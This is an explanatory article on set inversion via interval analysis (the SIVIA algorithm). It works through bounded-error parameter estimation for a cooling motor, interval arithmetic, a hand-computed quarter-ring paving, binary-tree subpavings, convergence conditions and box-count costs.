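# Set inversion with interval analysis: covering the inputs that satisfy an output requirement with boxes

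## The problem of finding every acceptable input

Set inversion is the problem of finding all the inputs of a function whose outputs meet a given requirement. If f is the function and Y is the set of acceptable outputs, the solution is the preimage of Y under f, written f⁻¹(Y), which is the set of all x with f(x) in Y. For most nonlinear functions no convenient formula describes this set, so numerical methods must approximate it. *Set Inversion via Interval-Analysis for Nonlinear Bounded-Error Estimation* (Jaulin and Walter, 1993) presents an algorithm called SIVIA (Set Inversion via Interval Analysis) that encloses the preimage between two unions of boxes, one inside it and one containing it. SIVIA cuts a region of inputs into smaller and smaller boxes and tests each one. Engineers use it to estimate model parameters, locate robots and choose controller settings.

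The notation f⁻¹ is slightly misleading, because f need not have an inverse. *Interval Robotics* (Jaulin, 2012), a set of course notes, gives the example f(x) = x² and Y = [4, 9]. The preimage of Y is [−3, −2] ∪ [2, 3], which has two separate pieces because x and −x have the same square. The image of a set X, by contrast, is the set of all outputs that f reaches from X. The image of [2, 3] is [4, 9], but the preimage of [4, 9] contains [−3, −2] as well as [2, 3]. Someone who found the solution 2.5 and explored only its neighbourhood would therefore miss the solutions in [−3, −2].

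### A motor cooling down

Suppose an engineer switches off a motor and wants to know how hot it was at that moment and how fast it loses heat. She assumes that after t minutes the motor is θ₁·exp(−θ₂t) degrees warmer than the room. Using a thermometer accurate to ±1 degree, she measures 30 degrees above room temperature after ten minutes and 18 after twenty. A pair (θ₁, θ₂) is acceptable if the model's prediction falls in [29, 31] at ten minutes and in [17, 19] at twenty. The pair (50, 0.05) is acceptable because it predicts 30.3 and 18.4, and so is (52, 0.054), which predicts 30.3 and 17.7. The pair (52, 0.05) is not acceptable because it predicts 31.5 at ten minutes.

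The set of all acceptable pairs (θ₁, θ₂) is the preimage f⁻¹(Y), where f maps each pair to its two predicted readings and Y is the rectangle [29, 31] × [17, 19]. In *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, Jaulin and Walter (1993) use the same formulation with errors. They define e(θ) as the vector of differences between the data and the model outputs, and E as the set of error vectors within the bounds, so the set of acceptable parameters is S = e⁻¹(E).

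With two readings and two unknowns, algebra is enough to solve the problem. If y₁ and y₂ are the true temperatures at ten and twenty minutes, then θ₁ = y₁²/y₂ and θ₂ = ln(y₁/y₂)/10. As y₁ and y₂ vary over their intervals, θ₁ ranges from about 44.3 to 56.5 and θ₂ from about 0.042 to 0.060, though not every combination is possible, as the failure of (52, 0.05) shows. So even with a thermometer that is never off by more than one degree, the possible starting temperatures span about twelve degrees. With a third reading, or a model with a few more terms, we would still need to find the acceptable values, but this algebra would no longer work.

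Jaulin and Walter allow the error bounds to come either from hard facts, such as a sensor's specification sheet, or simply from how much disagreement between model and data the user will accept. Calafiore (2026), in *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements*, gives the example of a LiDAR (laser ranging) sensor with ±3 cm repeatability, and also mentions calibration data and Gaussian distributions cut off at three standard deviations. The cut-off Gaussian is a weaker basis than the others because about one Gaussian error in 370 exceeds three standard deviations, and the true parameters may then lie outside the computed set, even if the computation was done carefully.

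### What a best fit leaves out

The more usual approach is to look for one best parameter vector, typically the one that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors,

j(θ) = Σ wᵢ (y(tᵢ) − yₘ(tᵢ, θ))²,

where y(tᵢ) is the measurement at time tᵢ, yₘ(tᵢ, θ) the model's prediction and wᵢ a weight. For the motor this gives θ₁ = 50 and θ₂ = 0.0511, which reproduces both readings exactly. Nothing in that perfect fit hints that 45 or 56 would also have been possible starting temperatures.

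When the model is nonlinear in its parameters, there is usually no formula for the minimum, so a program has to search for it step by step from an initial guess. Jaulin and Walter list five difficulties with this. The choice of starting point is largely guesswork. The search isn't guaranteed to reach the global minimum. If several parameter vectors do equally well, the program returns one and doesn't indicate that the others exist. In much of physics, chemistry and biology, people want to know which parameter values are acceptable, rather than which one optimizes a "somewhat artificial" criterion. Any uncertainty given for the estimate comes from large-sample theory whose assumptions Jaulin and Walter consider dubious.

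They concede that deterministic global optimization can deal with the first three. The case for computing a whole set therefore rests on the other two, of which the point about what people actually want seems stronger. Someone worried only about uncertainty could use Bayesian estimation, which gives a probability density over the parameters. Jaulin and Walter object that users then reduce the density to a single value, such as the most probable one, and lose the uncertainty. This objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to users who keep the density. A density also shows which of the acceptable values are more likely, which a set does not. However, Bayesian estimation requires somebody to supply a probability distribution for the noise. Calafiore argues that where equipment ages or the environment fluctuates, a plain bound on the errors is more credible than an assumption that they are Gaussian.

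An easy way to look for the whole set is to try many parameter vectors and keep those that pass. Keesman (1990), in *Membership-Set Estimation Using Random Scanning and Principal Component Analysis*, did this with random points for models of natural systems. Others lay a regular grid over the parameter space. Every point that passes is a solution, but the points in between remain untested, and Jaulin and Walter object that even an intensive search can miss a very small acceptable region.

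Suppose the engineer in the motor example searches θ₁ from 0 to 100 and θ₂ from 0 to 0.2. A grid with steps of 10 and 0.02 has 121 points, none of them acceptable. The acceptable pairs fill about 0.19% of the search region, so 500 random points would have roughly a 39% chance of missing them all. A finer grid would find some, but an empty result from a grid of any spacing does not by itself prove that no acceptable pair exists.

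### Where the method came from

The idea of bounding errors instead of giving them a distribution is older than SIVIA. Walter and Piet-Lahanier (1990) already surveyed techniques for this, known as set-membership or bounded-error estimation, in *Estimation of parameter bounds from bounded-error data*. If the model's output is linear in the parameters, the acceptable set is a convex polyhedron, and existing methods could compute its vertices exactly or enclose it in an ellipsoid or a box. For nonlinear models, Jaulin and Walter found very few guaranteed results, the exception being Milanese and Vicino's technique for signomial models (sums of products of powers of the parameters).

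Luc Jaulin started his doctoral thesis under Eric Walter in 1991, according to *Applied Interval Analysis* (Jaulin, Kieffer and colleagues, 2001). Two papers in 1993 set out the new method. The one on set inversion, in the journal *Automatica*, includes a proof of convergence and a comparison with signomial analysis on two test cases. The other, *Guaranteed nonlinear parameter estimation from bounded-error data via interval analysis* (Jaulin and Walter, 1993), covers guaranteed estimates of particular characteristics of the acceptable set, such as its volume or the smallest axis-aligned box around it. Ramon Moore, a pioneer of interval analysis, had suggested using intervals for the same purpose in *Parameter sets for bounded-error data* (1992), and Jaulin and Walter acknowledge that he did so independently.

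### Computing with intervals

What intervals add to the older search methods is a way to test infinitely many points at once. A box is a product of intervals, one for each coordinate, and its width is the length of its longest side, so [1, 2] × [−1, 3] has width 4. Interval arithmetic extends ordinary operations to intervals by returning the range of all possible results. These examples come from Jaulin:

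| Operation | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Addition | [−1, 3] + [2, 5] = [1, 8] |
| Multiplication | [−1, 3] · [2, 5] = [−5, 15] |
| Squaring | [−1, 3]² = [0, 9] |

The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower endpoints to the sum of their upper endpoints. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints, here −2, −5, 6 and 15. Squaring needs its own rule, because multiplying [−1, 3] by itself would give [−3, 9]. The −3 comes from multiplying −1 by 3, but the two factors in a square are always the same number.

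Interval arithmetic overestimates a range when a variable occurs several times in a formula, because it treats the occurrences as independent. This is called the dependency effect. For example, x − x is 0 for every x in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

An inclusion function lives with this. It is a rule F that returns, for any input box [x], an output box F([x]) containing every value that f takes on [x]. The output box may be too large but never too small. (Jaulin and Walter also ask that the width of F([x]) shrink to zero along with the width of [x], a condition they need only for convergence.) The easiest way to get one is to take the formula for f and replace each variable by its interval. For f(x) = x² + 2x + 4 on [−3, 4] this gives

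[0, 16] + [−6, 8] + 4 = [−2, 28],

while the true range is [3, 28].

Rewriting the formula sometimes helps. The same function is (x + 1)² + 3, and in that form the computation gives [−2, 5]² + 3 = [3, 28], which is exact. More generally, if a formula combines continuous elementary operations and each variable occurs only once in each output, the result is the smallest possible box. Many formulas can't be rewritten this way, and Jaulin notes that computing the best inclusion function for a polynomial is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases and most computer scientists doubt there is one. Cutting the input box into smaller boxes is a cruder remedy, but it doesn't require finding a better formula. On either half of [0, 1], x − x evaluates to [−0.5, 0.5], which is half the original error.

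### Inside, outside and undecided

With an inclusion function, the engineer can test whole boxes of parameters. Each parameter of the motor model occurs once in each prediction, so dependency does not widen the computed ranges. The predictions must fall in [29, 31] and [17, 19]. The ends of the ranges computed below are rounded outward so that each range still contains every prediction for its box.

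| θ₁ | θ₂ | Prediction at 10 min | Prediction at 20 min | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [49.5, 50.5] | [0.0495, 0.0505] | [29.8, 30.8] | [18.0, 18.8] | inside |
| [60, 70] | [0, 0.05] | [36.3, 70] | [22.0, 70] | outside |
| [50, 54] | [0.045, 0.055] | [28.8, 34.5] | [16.6, 22.0] | undecided |

Every pair in the top row's box is acceptable, including the infinitely many that are never tested, and none in the middle row's box are. The bottom row's box contains (50, 0.05), which passes, and (52, 0.05), which fails, so it would be wrong to accept or reject the whole box.

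Suppose now that boxes like these cover a whole starting region without overlapping. Such a cover is a paving, and a union of some of its boxes is a subpaving. The boxes proved inside form an inner approximation, a set contained in the preimage. Adding the undecided boxes gives an outer approximation, a set that contains all of the preimage within the starting region. (Researchers on neural networks prefer "under-approximation" and "over-approximation", as in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025).)

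A designer who needs settings that certainly work should choose them from the inner approximation, and can rule out only values that lie outside the outer one. If the outer approximation is empty, no parameters in the starting region agree with the data, so the model, the error bounds or the choice of region is wrong. Whatever the result, parameters outside the starting region remain untested.

An undecided box supports neither claim, and it doesn't have to straddle the edge of the preimage as the motor's does. If the output of the earlier example, x² + 2x + 4, must lie in [0, 30], all of [−3, 4] is acceptable, since the true range is [3, 28]. But the first formula gives [−2, 28], which extends below zero, so the box stays undecided. An overestimate can prevent a correct verdict in this way, but it can't produce a wrong one. Repeated halving settles this box. After the first cut, the formula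 gives [5.25, 28] on [0.5, 4], which meets the requirement, and [−2, 14] on [−3, 0.5], which is still undecided. A second cut leaves only [−3, −1.25] undecided, and a third settles that.

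## The SIVIA algorithm step by step

The three cuts that settled the interval [−3, 4] amount to a small run of SIVIA. For a general problem the user supplies an inclusion function F for f, the set Y of acceptable outputs, a starting region (the root box) and a tolerance ε, which is the width at or below which the program stops cutting. The program keeps the boxes it has yet to test on a stack, a list from which it always takes the box it added last. Apart from one small addition, this is the procedure of Jaulin and Walter:

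```
put the root box on the stack
while the stack is not empty:
    take the top box [x] off the stack
    if F([x]) ⊆ Y:             add [x] to the inside list
    else if F([x]) ∩ Y = ∅:    add [x] to the outside list
    else if w([x]) ≤ ε:        add [x] to the undecided list
    else:                      bisect [x] and put both halves on the stack
```

Here w([x]) is the width of the box [x]. Bisecting a box means cutting it in half across its longest side, so [1, 2] × [−1, 3] becomes [1, 2] × [−1, 1] and [1, 2] × [1, 3]. If several sides tie for longest, *Guaranteed set computation with subpavings* (Kieffer, Jaulin and colleagues, 2000) cuts the one with the lowest index, and the examples below do the same.

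The outside list is an addition to Jaulin and Walter's algorithm, which discards those boxes because anything missing from the other two lists must be outside. The `pave` function documented in JuliaIntervals' *IntervalConstraintProgramming.jl API* also returns only an inner list and a boundary list.

When Y is a box, both tests compare interval endpoints. Jaulin gives an example with two requirements, x₁² + x₂² in [1, 2] and x₁ + sin x₂ in [0, 1], so Y is [1, 2] × [0, 1]. A box of inputs is inside if both output intervals lie within their limits, and outside if at least one of them doesn't overlap its limits.

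An equation can also be treated as set inversion. For x₁² + x₂² − 1 = 0, Jaulin takes Y = {0}. No box of positive width can then pass the inside test, because the function would have to equal zero on the whole box. The inside list therefore stays empty, and the undecided boxes form a thin chain around the circle. Solutions could lie in these boxes, but we can't conclude that a box contains one just because it is undecided.

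### Why the lists bracket the preimage

X denotes the preimage f⁻¹(Y), and [x]₀ denotes the root box. The proof requires only that F([x]) contain f(x) for every x in [x].

- If [x] is on the inside list, then for any x in it, f(x) lies in F([x]), which lies in Y. So x belongs to X.
- If [x] is on the outside list, then f(x) lies in F([x]), which has no point in common with Y. So x doesn't belong to X.
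- The program never loses a point of the root box. At each pass it either moves a box to a list or replaces it with two halves that cover it. When the stack is empty, every point of the root box therefore lies in a box on one of the three lists, and a point of X can't be in an outside box.

Together these give

inside ⊆ X ∩ [x]₀ ⊆ inside ∪ undecided.

The loop also terminates, because in n dimensions, n successive bisections at least halve the width of a box. After finitely many bisections, every remaining box is narrow enough for the width test to stop further bisection.

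This argument holds for any ε and any shape of Y, however tight F is, though these determine whether the gap between the two sides closes as ε shrinks. It also holds if the user interrupts the run, provided she counts the boxes still on the stack as undecided. Neighbouring boxes share a face, so a point on that face can belong to both an inside box and an undecided box, but not to both an inside box and an outside one.

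The proof uses only containment, so the user can choose the inclusion function, and the choice matters a good deal in practice. In *Interval Constraint Solving for Camera Control and Motion Planning*, Benhamou, Goualard and colleagues describe SIVIA as one instance of a general test-and-split procedure that other researchers have used with different tests. They criticize SIVIA because replacing each variable by its interval can give very wide output intervals, and the program then has to split many times.

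One alternative, which *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) lists as the other commonly used option, comes from the mean value theorem. For a function of one variable it is

f(m) + f′([x]) · ([x] − m),

where m is the midpoint of [x] and f′([x]) is an interval containing every slope of f on [x]. Take the earlier function x² + 2x + 4:

| Input | Replacing x by its interval | Mean value form | True range |
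| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−3, 4] | [−2, 28] | [−29.75, 40.25] | [3, 28] |
| [−1.1, −0.9] | [2.61, 3.41] | [2.98, 3.02] | [3, 3.01] |

The mean value form is much worse on the wide interval and much better on the narrow one. A program can compute both and keep their intersection, because the true range lies in each.

### Rounding

A computer stores only finitely many numbers, so it has to round, and careless rounding would break the proof. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and the requirement is that x₁² + x₂² lie in [4, 9]. The box [1, 1.2] × [2.5, 2.75] has a corner at (1.2, 2.75), where the function equals 1.44 + 7.5625 = 9.0025, just over the limit. Rounding to the nearest number turns 7.5625 into 7.56, so the computed upper bound becomes 9.00 and the program accepts a box that contains an unacceptable point.

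Outward rounding fixes this problem by rounding every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up. Then 7.5625 becomes 7.57, the upper bound is 9.01, and the box stays undecided. The computed output box always contains the exact one, so the program still evaluates an inclusion function and the proof needs no change.

Benhamou and colleagues point out that IEEE 754, the standard for computer arithmetic, requires correct rounding only for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. The accuracy of other functions, such as the exponential in the motor model, depends on the implementation, so a program has to widen their results by more than the possible error. Constants such as π must also be enclosed in intervals. The code in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) encloses the constants and moves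 each endpoint outward by two units in its last stored digit at every operation.

If the machine also can't store the limits of Y exactly, the program should use a slightly smaller Y for the inside test and a slightly larger one for the outside test. Rounding the midpoint when cutting a box leaves no gap, because both halves use the same rounded value.

### A quarter of a ring, by hand

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂², Y = [4, 9], and let the root box be [0, 4] × [0, 4]. The solution set is the quarter of a ring between the circles of radius 2 and 3, whose area is 5π/4, or about 3.93. Each variable occurs once and is never negative, so for a box [a, b] × [c, d] the exact range is

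F([a, b] × [c, d]) = [a² + c², b² + d²].

Because these ranges are exact, every undecided box in this example really does contain both acceptable and unacceptable points.

The first run uses ε = 1. The root box gives [0, 32], which overlaps [4, 9] without fitting inside it, so the program cuts the box into [0, 2] × [0, 4] and [2, 4] × [0, 4]. These give [0, 20] and [4, 32], so the program cuts both again. On the next two levels it can reject only one box larger than a unit square, [3, 4] × [2, 4], whose outputs lie in [13, 32]. It cuts the rest into unit squares. The results for all the unit squares are below, including the two in the rejected box, with x₁ running from left to right and x₂ from bottom to top.

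| | x₁ in [0, 1] | x₁ in [1, 2] | x₁ in [2, 3] | x₁ in [3, 4] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₂ in [3, 4] | [9, 17] undecided | [10, 20] outside | [13, 25] outside | [18, 32] outside |
| x₂ in [2, 3] | [4, 10] undecided | [5, 13] undecided | [8, 18] undecided | [13, 25] outside |
| x₂ in [1, 2] | [1, 5] undecided | [2, 8] undecided | [5, 13] undecided | [10, 20] outside |
| x₂ in [0, 1] | [0, 2] outside | [1, 5] undecided | [4, 10] undecided | [9, 17] undecided |

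Ten squares are undecided and none is inside, so the program has established only that the area lies between 0 and 10.

The square [0, 1] × [3, 4] is undecided because its outputs, which run from 9 to 17, include the acceptable value 9. Within the square, the function takes this value only at (0, 3), but the outside test requires that F([x]) and Y have nothing in common, so one shared endpoint is enough to keep the square.

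With ε = 0.5, the program cuts each of the ten undecided squares into quarters. In the square [1, 2] × [1, 2], the quarter [1.5, 2] × [1.5, 2] gives [4.5, 8] and is inside. The quarter nearest the origin, [1, 1.5] × [1, 1.5], gives [2, 4.5] and is undecided. The other two quarters each give [3.25, 6.25] and are also undecided. The following table counts the quarters for all ten squares. Mirror-image squares share a row, and the counts are for each square.

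| Unit squares | Inside | Undecided | Outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0, 1] × [1, 2] and [1, 2] × [0, 1] | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| [1, 2] × [1, 2] | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| [0, 1] × [2, 3] and [2, 3] × [0, 1] | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| [1, 2] × [2, 3] and [2, 3] × [1, 2] | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| [0, 1] × [3, 4] and [3, 4] × [0, 1] | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| [2, 3] × [2, 3] | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total over the ten squares | 7 | 20 | 13 |

Each quarter has area 0.25, so the inside area is 1.75 and the undecided area is 5. The true area must therefore lie between 1.75 and 6.75, and it is about 3.93. The run takes 79 box tests, more than the 64 needed to test every half-unit square directly. Rejecting large boxes whole reduces the total number of tests only at finer tolerances.

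Existing software may give different totals. Kieffer and colleagues and Jaulin's course notes stop cutting only when the width is strictly less than ε, and under that rule ε = 1 already gives 1.75 and 5. Rounding can also change the totals. The box [2, 2.5] × [0, 1] gives [4, 7.25], which only just passes because its lower endpoint is exactly 4. The two-unit widening in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* would put the computed endpoint slightly below 4 and move two quarter squares from inside to undecided, giving totals of 1.25 and 5.5.

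The order in which the program tests boxes does not change the totals, because each verdict depends on that box alone, but it does affect memory use. Jaulin's course notes use a queue, where the program takes the oldest box first and so finishes all the boxes of one size before starting on smaller ones. At ε = 0.5, the queue for the ring grows to about thirty boxes, while a stack never holds more than seven. However, stopping a queue-based run early gives a picture of fairly even resolution, while a stack may leave half the region untouched.

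### Storing the boxes in a binary tree

A plain list of boxes is awkward to compute with. To test whether a new box lies within the union of a thousand listed boxes, a program may have to compare it with all of them and then check that the ones it overlaps cover it completely. Kieffer and colleagues avoid this by allowing only boxes made by repeatedly bisecting one root box under a fixed rule. They call a union of such boxes a regular subpaving. SIVIA produces regular subpavings without extra work because it makes its boxes by bisection.

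The fixed rule turns the subpaving into a binary tree. The root node stands for the root box, and a node's left and right children stand for the lower and upper halves of its box. A node without children is a leaf, and its whole box belongs to the subpaving. If a node has only one child, the other half of its box doesn't belong to the subpaving.

In the ring example, the program reaches [2, 2.5] × [0, 1] from the root by going right, left, left, left, left:

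SIVIA bisects an undecided box across its longest side. Starting from [2, 4] × [0, 4] and following one of the two halves after each bisection gives this sequence: [2, 4] × [0, 4] → [2, 4] × [0, 2] → [2, 3] × [0, 2] → [2, 3] × [0, 1] → [2, 2.5] × [0, 1].

The tree doesn't have to store coordinates, because the path to a node determines its box. Quadtrees in computer graphics work similarly, but they cut a square into four at once. In n dimensions, the same approach produces 2ⁿ pieces at every cut, while bisection always produces two.

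Merging keeps the tree small. If both halves of a box are leaves, the program deletes them and makes the parent a leaf. If both halves are empty, it deletes the parent as well. In any other case it attaches the two subtrees to the parent as they are. For the ring at ε = 0.5, merging reduces the outer approximation from 26 boxes (6 inside and 20 undecided) to 10. For example, [2, 3] × [0, 2] becomes a single leaf.

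Merging applies only to siblings, not to every pair of boxes that fit together. The inside boxes [0, 0.5] × [2, 2.5] and [0.5, 1] × [2, 2.5] would form a rectangle, but they have different parents, so they stay separate. Their mirror image, [2, 2.5] × [0, 1], passed as one box. The difference comes entirely from the rule of cutting x₁ first when the sides are equal.

Set operations on two trees with the same root box work by recursion. To intersect two subpavings, the program does the following at each node:

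1. If either subpaving is empty here, return the empty set.
2. If one of them is the whole box, return the other.
3. Otherwise intersect the two left subtrees, intersect the two right subtrees, and merge the results.

Suppose the user wants only the part of the ring with x₁ ≥ 2. The tree for [2, 4] × [0, 4] has an empty left half and a full right half. The program drops the left half of the ring's tree and returns the right half unchanged, without examining the boxes in either. Union has the same structure, but if one subpaving is the whole box, the program returns it, and if one is empty, the program returns the other.

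The preimage of Y₁ ∩ Y₂ is the intersection of the preimages of Y₁ and Y₂, so a program can compute one subpaving for each requirement and intersect them later, as long as they all start from the same root box.

To test whether a box [z] lies inside a subpaving, the program again starts at the root. If it reaches a leaf whose box contains [z], then [z] is inside. If the current subtree is empty or its root box doesn't meet [z], then [z] is outside. Otherwise, the program cuts [z] along the line where the node's box was divided and tests each piece against the matching subtree. If all the pieces are inside, so is [z], and if they are all outside, [z] is outside. Otherwise, it is undecided.

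An implementation can go wrong at the last step, which Kieffer and colleagues write as an interval version of the logical AND, with 1 for inside, 0 for outside and [0, 1] for undecided. In the usual arithmetic of such values, which Jaulin defines, 1 AND 0 is 0. This would label a box lying half inside as outside, and SIVIA would then discard solutions. Kieffer and colleagues specify that the result must be [0, 1] for a box that overlaps the boundary, so the operator has to follow that description and not the usual arithmetic.

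### When Y is itself a subpaving

With the recursive test, Y no longer has to be a box. SIVIA computes F([x]) as before and then tests whether that output box lies inside the tree for Y. Kieffer and colleagues write the algorithm recursively. If F([x]) is outside Y, the algorithm returns nothing. If F([x]) is inside Y, or [x] is too small to cut, it returns [x]. Otherwise, it runs on both halves of [x] and merges the results. This version returns only the outer approximation. A user who also wants the inner approximation needs a second tree that leaves out the undecided boxes.

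Cutting the output box along the tree gives better results than testing it against each piece of Y in turn. Take Y = [2, 4] ∪ [4, 6] with root [0, 8], and an output interval [3, 5]. Neither piece of Y contains [3, 5], but the program cuts it at 4 into [3, 4] and [4, 5], each of which lies in one piece, and so correctly classifies it as inside Y. Jaulin gives an example where testing each piece separately fails. Every real number satisfies "x ≤ 7 or x ≥ 6", but on the interval [5, 8] each condition is undecided, and combining two undecided results gives another undecided result.

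Sometimes Y is a subpaving because it comes from an earlier inversion. If Y = g⁻¹(Z), then f⁻¹(Y) is the set of inputs that f followed by g sends into Z, and a program can compute it in two stages. The first stage approximates Y by an inner subpaving Y⁻ and an outer subpaving Y⁺. The second stage should accept a box [x] only if F([x]) lies in Y⁻, and reject it only if F([x]) does not intersect Y⁺. Both decisions are then correct for the true Y, though the undecided layer from the first stage enlarges that of the second.

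Kieffer and colleagues show this build-up in a two-dimensional example. They first use SIVIA with ε = 0.1 to enclose the points where x₁⁴ − x₁² + 4x₂² lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Then they enclose the image of that subpaving under a function with two quadratic components. Finally, they use SIVIA again to enclose the points of [−5, 5] × [−5, 5] that the function maps into this image. The result contains the original subpaving, slightly enlarged by the accumulated error, and pieces that weren't there at the start. The new pieces appear because the function, like x², sends several inputs to the same output, so they aren't numerical artefacts.

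### Optimizers and verifiers that also split boxes

Interval branch-and-bound methods for optimization are similar to SIVIA in that they also split boxes and evaluate inclusion functions. The textbook by Jaulin and colleagues covers two of them, the Moore–Skelboe algorithm and Hansen's. To minimise a function j, such a method keeps the lowest value of j found so far. It computes a lower bound for j on each box and discards the box if the bound exceeds that value, because the minimum can't be there.

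This discards boxes that SIVIA has to keep. All the pairs (θ₁, θ₂) in the motor box [49.5, 50.5] × [0.0495, 0.0505] are acceptable. But throughout that box the predicted reading at twenty minutes is above 18.02 and the measured one is 18, so with equal weights the sum of squared errors is more than 0.0004. The best fit has a sum of zero, so the optimizer discards the entire box as soon as it has tried a point close enough to the best fit. Whether it discards a box depends on what it has already found elsewhere, so the order of the search matters, which it doesn't for SIVIA. If the user fixes a threshold c in advance and wants every θ with j(θ) ≤ c, the problem is set inversion again, with Y = (−∞, c].

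A verifier only decides whether a property holds on a whole region. To check whether all of [0, 4] × [0, 4] satisfies the ring requirement, it could evaluate the function at (0, 0), get 0, which fails the requirement, and stop. SIVIA at ε = 0.5 runs all 79 tests and shows roughly where the acceptable points are. If the property does hold everywhere, the two methods do about the same work, because a verifier must cover the whole region to confirm it. Jaulin and Burger present a verifier for stability that decides whether the set of parameters that agree with the data lies inside the set for which the model is stable, without having to map either set.

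Researchers also use such checks to finish mathematical proofs. In *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, the code checks the hypotheses of a theorem by splitting a box into cells. It discards a cell once interval arithmetic shows that the cell lies outside the set in question or contains no violating point. The proof of the main theorem in *Entropy bounds and global couplings for union-closed families* (2026), a paper on collections of sets that contain the union of any two of their members, also relies partly on a box search. For a function f of two variables and a box with a chosen centre (c, d), the code uses the bound

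f(x, y) ≥ f(c, d) − M₁ρ₁ − M₂ρ₂,

where M₁ and M₂ bound the size of the slopes of f in the two directions and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the greatest distances from the centre to the edges. This is the lower half of the mean value form. Only a lower bound matters here, so the code can round this expression downward and never needs the upper endpoint.

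## When the boxes converge, and what they cost

SIVIA's lists bracket the preimage at any tolerance ε, but the gap between the inner and outer approximations doesn't always close as ε shrinks. Jaulin and Walter say that it closes "under a few realistic technical conditions" and give the proof in their *Automatica* paper. Kieffer and colleagues note that the proof extends easily to the case where Y is a subpaving. The argument below gives one set of sufficient conditions. Its measure of closeness is the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a point in either of two sets to the nearest point in the other.

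### What has to hold

The outer approximation converges to the preimage if the root box is bounded, Y includes its boundary, and the width of F([x]) goes to zero with the width of [x]. Let δ be the largest width of F([x]) over boxes of width ε or less. If a box this small is undecided, F([x]) contains a point of Y as well as f(x) for every x in the box, so each of these outputs lies within δ of Y. As ε goes to zero, so does δ, and the only points that stay in the outer approximation at every tolerance are those whose outputs lie in Y.

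It also follows that if the root box contains no solution, the program will prove this at some finite tolerance. In that case, the distance from f(x) to Y has a positive minimum over the root box, and the program rejects every box once δ falls below that minimum.

The condition on widths holds only if f is continuous, because two nearby inputs share a small box and their outputs must then share a small box too. The condition also fails when one of the inputs is an interval representing an unknown disturbance, because that interval keeps its width as [x] shrinks.

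The inner approximation needs a further condition to converge. If a solution x has an output strictly inside Y, at a distance r from the edge, the program accepts the box containing x once δ is less than r. A solution whose output lies exactly on the edge of Y has no such margin, but accepted boxes still come arbitrarily close to it if there are solutions with a margin arbitrarily close to it. In the ring example, a point at radius 3 has output 9, which is on the edge of [4, 9], but a small step towards the origin brings the output below 9.

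If some solutions have no such neighbours, the inner approximation converges only to the rest of the set. The requirement x²(1 − x) ≤ 0 holds for x = 0 and for every x ≥ 1. On [−2, 2], the inside boxes fill [1, 2] but never reach the isolated solution at 0, so their Hausdorff distance to the solution set stays at 1 for every ε.

### Two cases where the inside list stays empty

Suppose x² must lie in [−1, 0]. The only solution is 0, so no box of positive width can pass the inside test, as with the equation of the circle. If the search starts from [−1, 1], each round of cuts leaves two undecided intervals, one on either side of 0. The outer approximation therefore shrinks to the solution, 0, but the inner approximation is empty at every tolerance.

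Now let f(x) = x − x and Y = (−∞, 0]. Every x is a solution, but because of the dependency effect, interval arithmetic returns [−w, w] on an interval of width w, which always overlaps Y and never fits inside it. If the root box is [0, 1] and ε is 1/1024, the program ends with 1,024 undecided boxes covering the root box, and it has not proved that any of them lies inside the solution set. The inclusion function satisfies the width condition, since 2w goes to zero with w, and the solution set is thick, since it fills the root box. The convergence argument still fails because f maps every solution to 0, which is on the boundary of Y.

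A better inclusion function can fix only the second problem. For x − x, the mean value form takes the value of f at the midpoint, which is 0, and adds the slope, 1 − 1 = 0, times the half-width. The result is exactly 0, so the program accepts the root box at the first test. In general, if Y is a box and F returns exact ranges, the program accepts any box that contains only solutions. The inner approximation then converges whenever every solution has solid regions of solutions arbitrarily close to it. The single point {0} contains no solid region, so no inclusion function can help there.

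If the user can relax the requirement slightly, both problems go away. With x² in [−1, 10⁻⁶], the program accepts [−1/1024, 0] and [0, 1/1024] once ε is small enough for it to reach them. With x − x ≤ 0.01, it accepts any interval no wider than 0.01.

### How many boxes

If the inclusion function is good, the undecided boxes lie along the boundary of the preimage, which has one dimension fewer than the input space. A flat sheet across an n-dimensional cube of width w₀ passes through about (w₀/ε)^(n−1) boxes of width ε. A curved or folded boundary multiplies this count by a constant.

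The quarter ring has two curved edges, and its undecided boxes are easy to count because its ranges are exact. For ε = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, SIVIA runs 50/ε − 21 tests and leaves exactly 10/ε boxes undecided.

| ε | Undecided boxes | Undecided area | Box tests | Squares in a full grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 29 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 5 | 79 | 64 |
| 1/4 | 40 | 2.5 | 179 | 256 |
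| 1/8 | 80 | 1.25 | 379 | 1,024 |
| 1/32 | 320 | 0.31 | 1,579 | 16,384 |

Halving ε doubles the number of undecided boxes here and multiplies it by 2⁵ = 32 in six dimensions. The next table uses w₀/ε = 100, which resolves each variable to 1% of its range, and leaves out the constant. The storage figures are based on 8 bytes per endpoint.

| n | Undecided boxes, roughly | Storage for them | Most boxes on the stack |
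| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 3 kB | 15 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 480 kB | 22 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 64 MB | 29 |
| 6 | 10,000,000,000 | 960 GB | 43 |

The last column grows slowly because a stack makes the program finish one half of a box before it starts on the other. Each bisection takes one box off the stack and puts two on, so the stack grows by one. Halving the width of a cube takes n bisections, so the program can make at most n⌈log₂(w₀/ε)⌉ bisections in a row before it reaches boxes too small to cut. Adding one for the root box gives the maximum number of boxes on the stack. For the ring at ε = 0.5, this is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, as in the run by hand.

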